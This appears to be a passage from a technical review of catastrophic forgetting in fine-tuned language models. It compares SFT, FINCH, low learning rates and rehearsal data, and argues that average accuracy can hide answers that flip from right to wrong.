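With FINCH, models learned as much as with SFT and forgot very little. The small fixed rate prevented most of the forgetting, but models learned only about half as much, and with DFT they barely learned the facts. Summed over both models and all three tasks (the others were chemistry and instructions in Galician), the average changes come to a loss of 61.9 points with SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. On Qwen3-4B, learning about the invented authors also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 13.9 points with SFT and 2.6 with FINCH.

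Prashant and colleagues chose each method's model by its score on the new task, a selection rule that Joshi and colleagues criticise. The table therefore shows SFT at a damaging learning rate and at a very low one. An intermediate learning rate with small batches might bring SFT closer to FINCH's results.

The bound only loosely explains why the schedule works. If C's probability fell from 0.01 to one in a million, $\sqrt{L}$ would rise from 2.1 to 3.7, but the gradient on the logits would hardly grow. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a version of Adam, which largely cancels differences in gradient size. FINCH may help mainly because it keeps the first steps small. That would fit the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, where most of the damage occurred within the first 50 of 150 steps.

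### Where a low rate isn't enough

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection about learning rates. In their low-rate runs, the model missed the target score even after ten passes through the data. But those runs used Self-SFT, so they don't show what a low rate does with an expert's demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama on expert answers. The model learned more of MMLU when they lowered the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and used much smaller batches.

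Their own results still partly support Chen and colleagues. A third pass at a low learning rate improved the science score slightly, but it stayed below the score from two passes at a higher rate. Gaining the last few points on the new task with SFT may therefore require more forgetting.

A learning rate that is safe for one task may be unsafe for a long series of tasks. *GAIN* (2026) used LoRA at a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting in a single domain, but average forgetting reached 10.2% after eight domains in sequence. The paper concludes that the problem is structural and that tuning the rate won't solve it. Joshi and colleagues found no catastrophic forgetting when they used SFT to train on three tasks in sequence, but small losses have less chance to add up over three tasks than over eight.

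The choice of data can matter even when the learning rate stays the same. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to classify the stance of Chinese texts at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. SFT alone lowered the average on four unrelated tests by 4.3 points. When they mixed in questions and answers that the original model had generated for four other tasks, that average rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task just as well. The added text was off-policy because it came from a frozen copy of the model. Rehearsing only one other task still lowered the average by 4.0 points, so the mixed data probably helped by exercising a range of old abilities.

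### Losses hidden in an average

In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, the highest learning rate lowered scores on tests that require written answers by 20 to 49 points, but multiple-choice scores by only 3 to 8. This suggests that SFT damages the ability to produce a suitable answer more than the knowledge behind it. Adding multiple-choice tests to an average therefore makes any method look safer.

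The choice of tests can change which method scores higher. On science with the 7-billion-parameter model, gain minus forgetting is 33.2 for SFT and 33.8 for self-distillation over all nine tests, but about 32.4 and 31.4 over the five tests with written answers. Both differences are small, and the order reverses mostly because self-distillation lost 15.6 points on instruction following while SFT lost 9.0.

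Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical questions at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and compared its answers on four unrelated tests before and after. Of all the answers, 3.56% went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Average accuracy, the usual measure of forgetting, therefore rose by 0.05 points and showed no forgetting.

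They therefore also report the share of previously correct answers that are still correct after training. The difference between the two measures is large in a sweep of learning rates for Qwen3-1.7B on the Chinese stance task:

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task | Average change on four other tests | Previously correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97.0% |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | +3.3 | −0.7 | 94.7% |
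| $10^{-6}$ | +10.5 | −2.0 | 89.6% |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82.2% |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.1 | −28.0 | 32.9% |

At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, average accuracy fell by 3 points, but the model got nearly 18% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Accuracy on one of the four tests fell by almost 20 points. The lowest rate was best on every measure here, though the gains are noisy with two seeds per rate, as the dip at $3 \times 10^{-7}$ shows.

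This measure strengthens the case for small steps but also exposes a weakness in the evidence for them. Piskorz and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both measure retention by average accuracy, so a 1-point change at a low learning rate could hide a larger number of lost answers. The on-policy results have the same weakness, and a comparison of lost answers could favour either small steps or on-policy data.

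A lost answer doesn't always mean lost knowledge, and some of the 3.56% were probably lucky guesses. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both written and multiple-choice form, which would help separate knowledge that is gone from knowledge the model no longer expresses.
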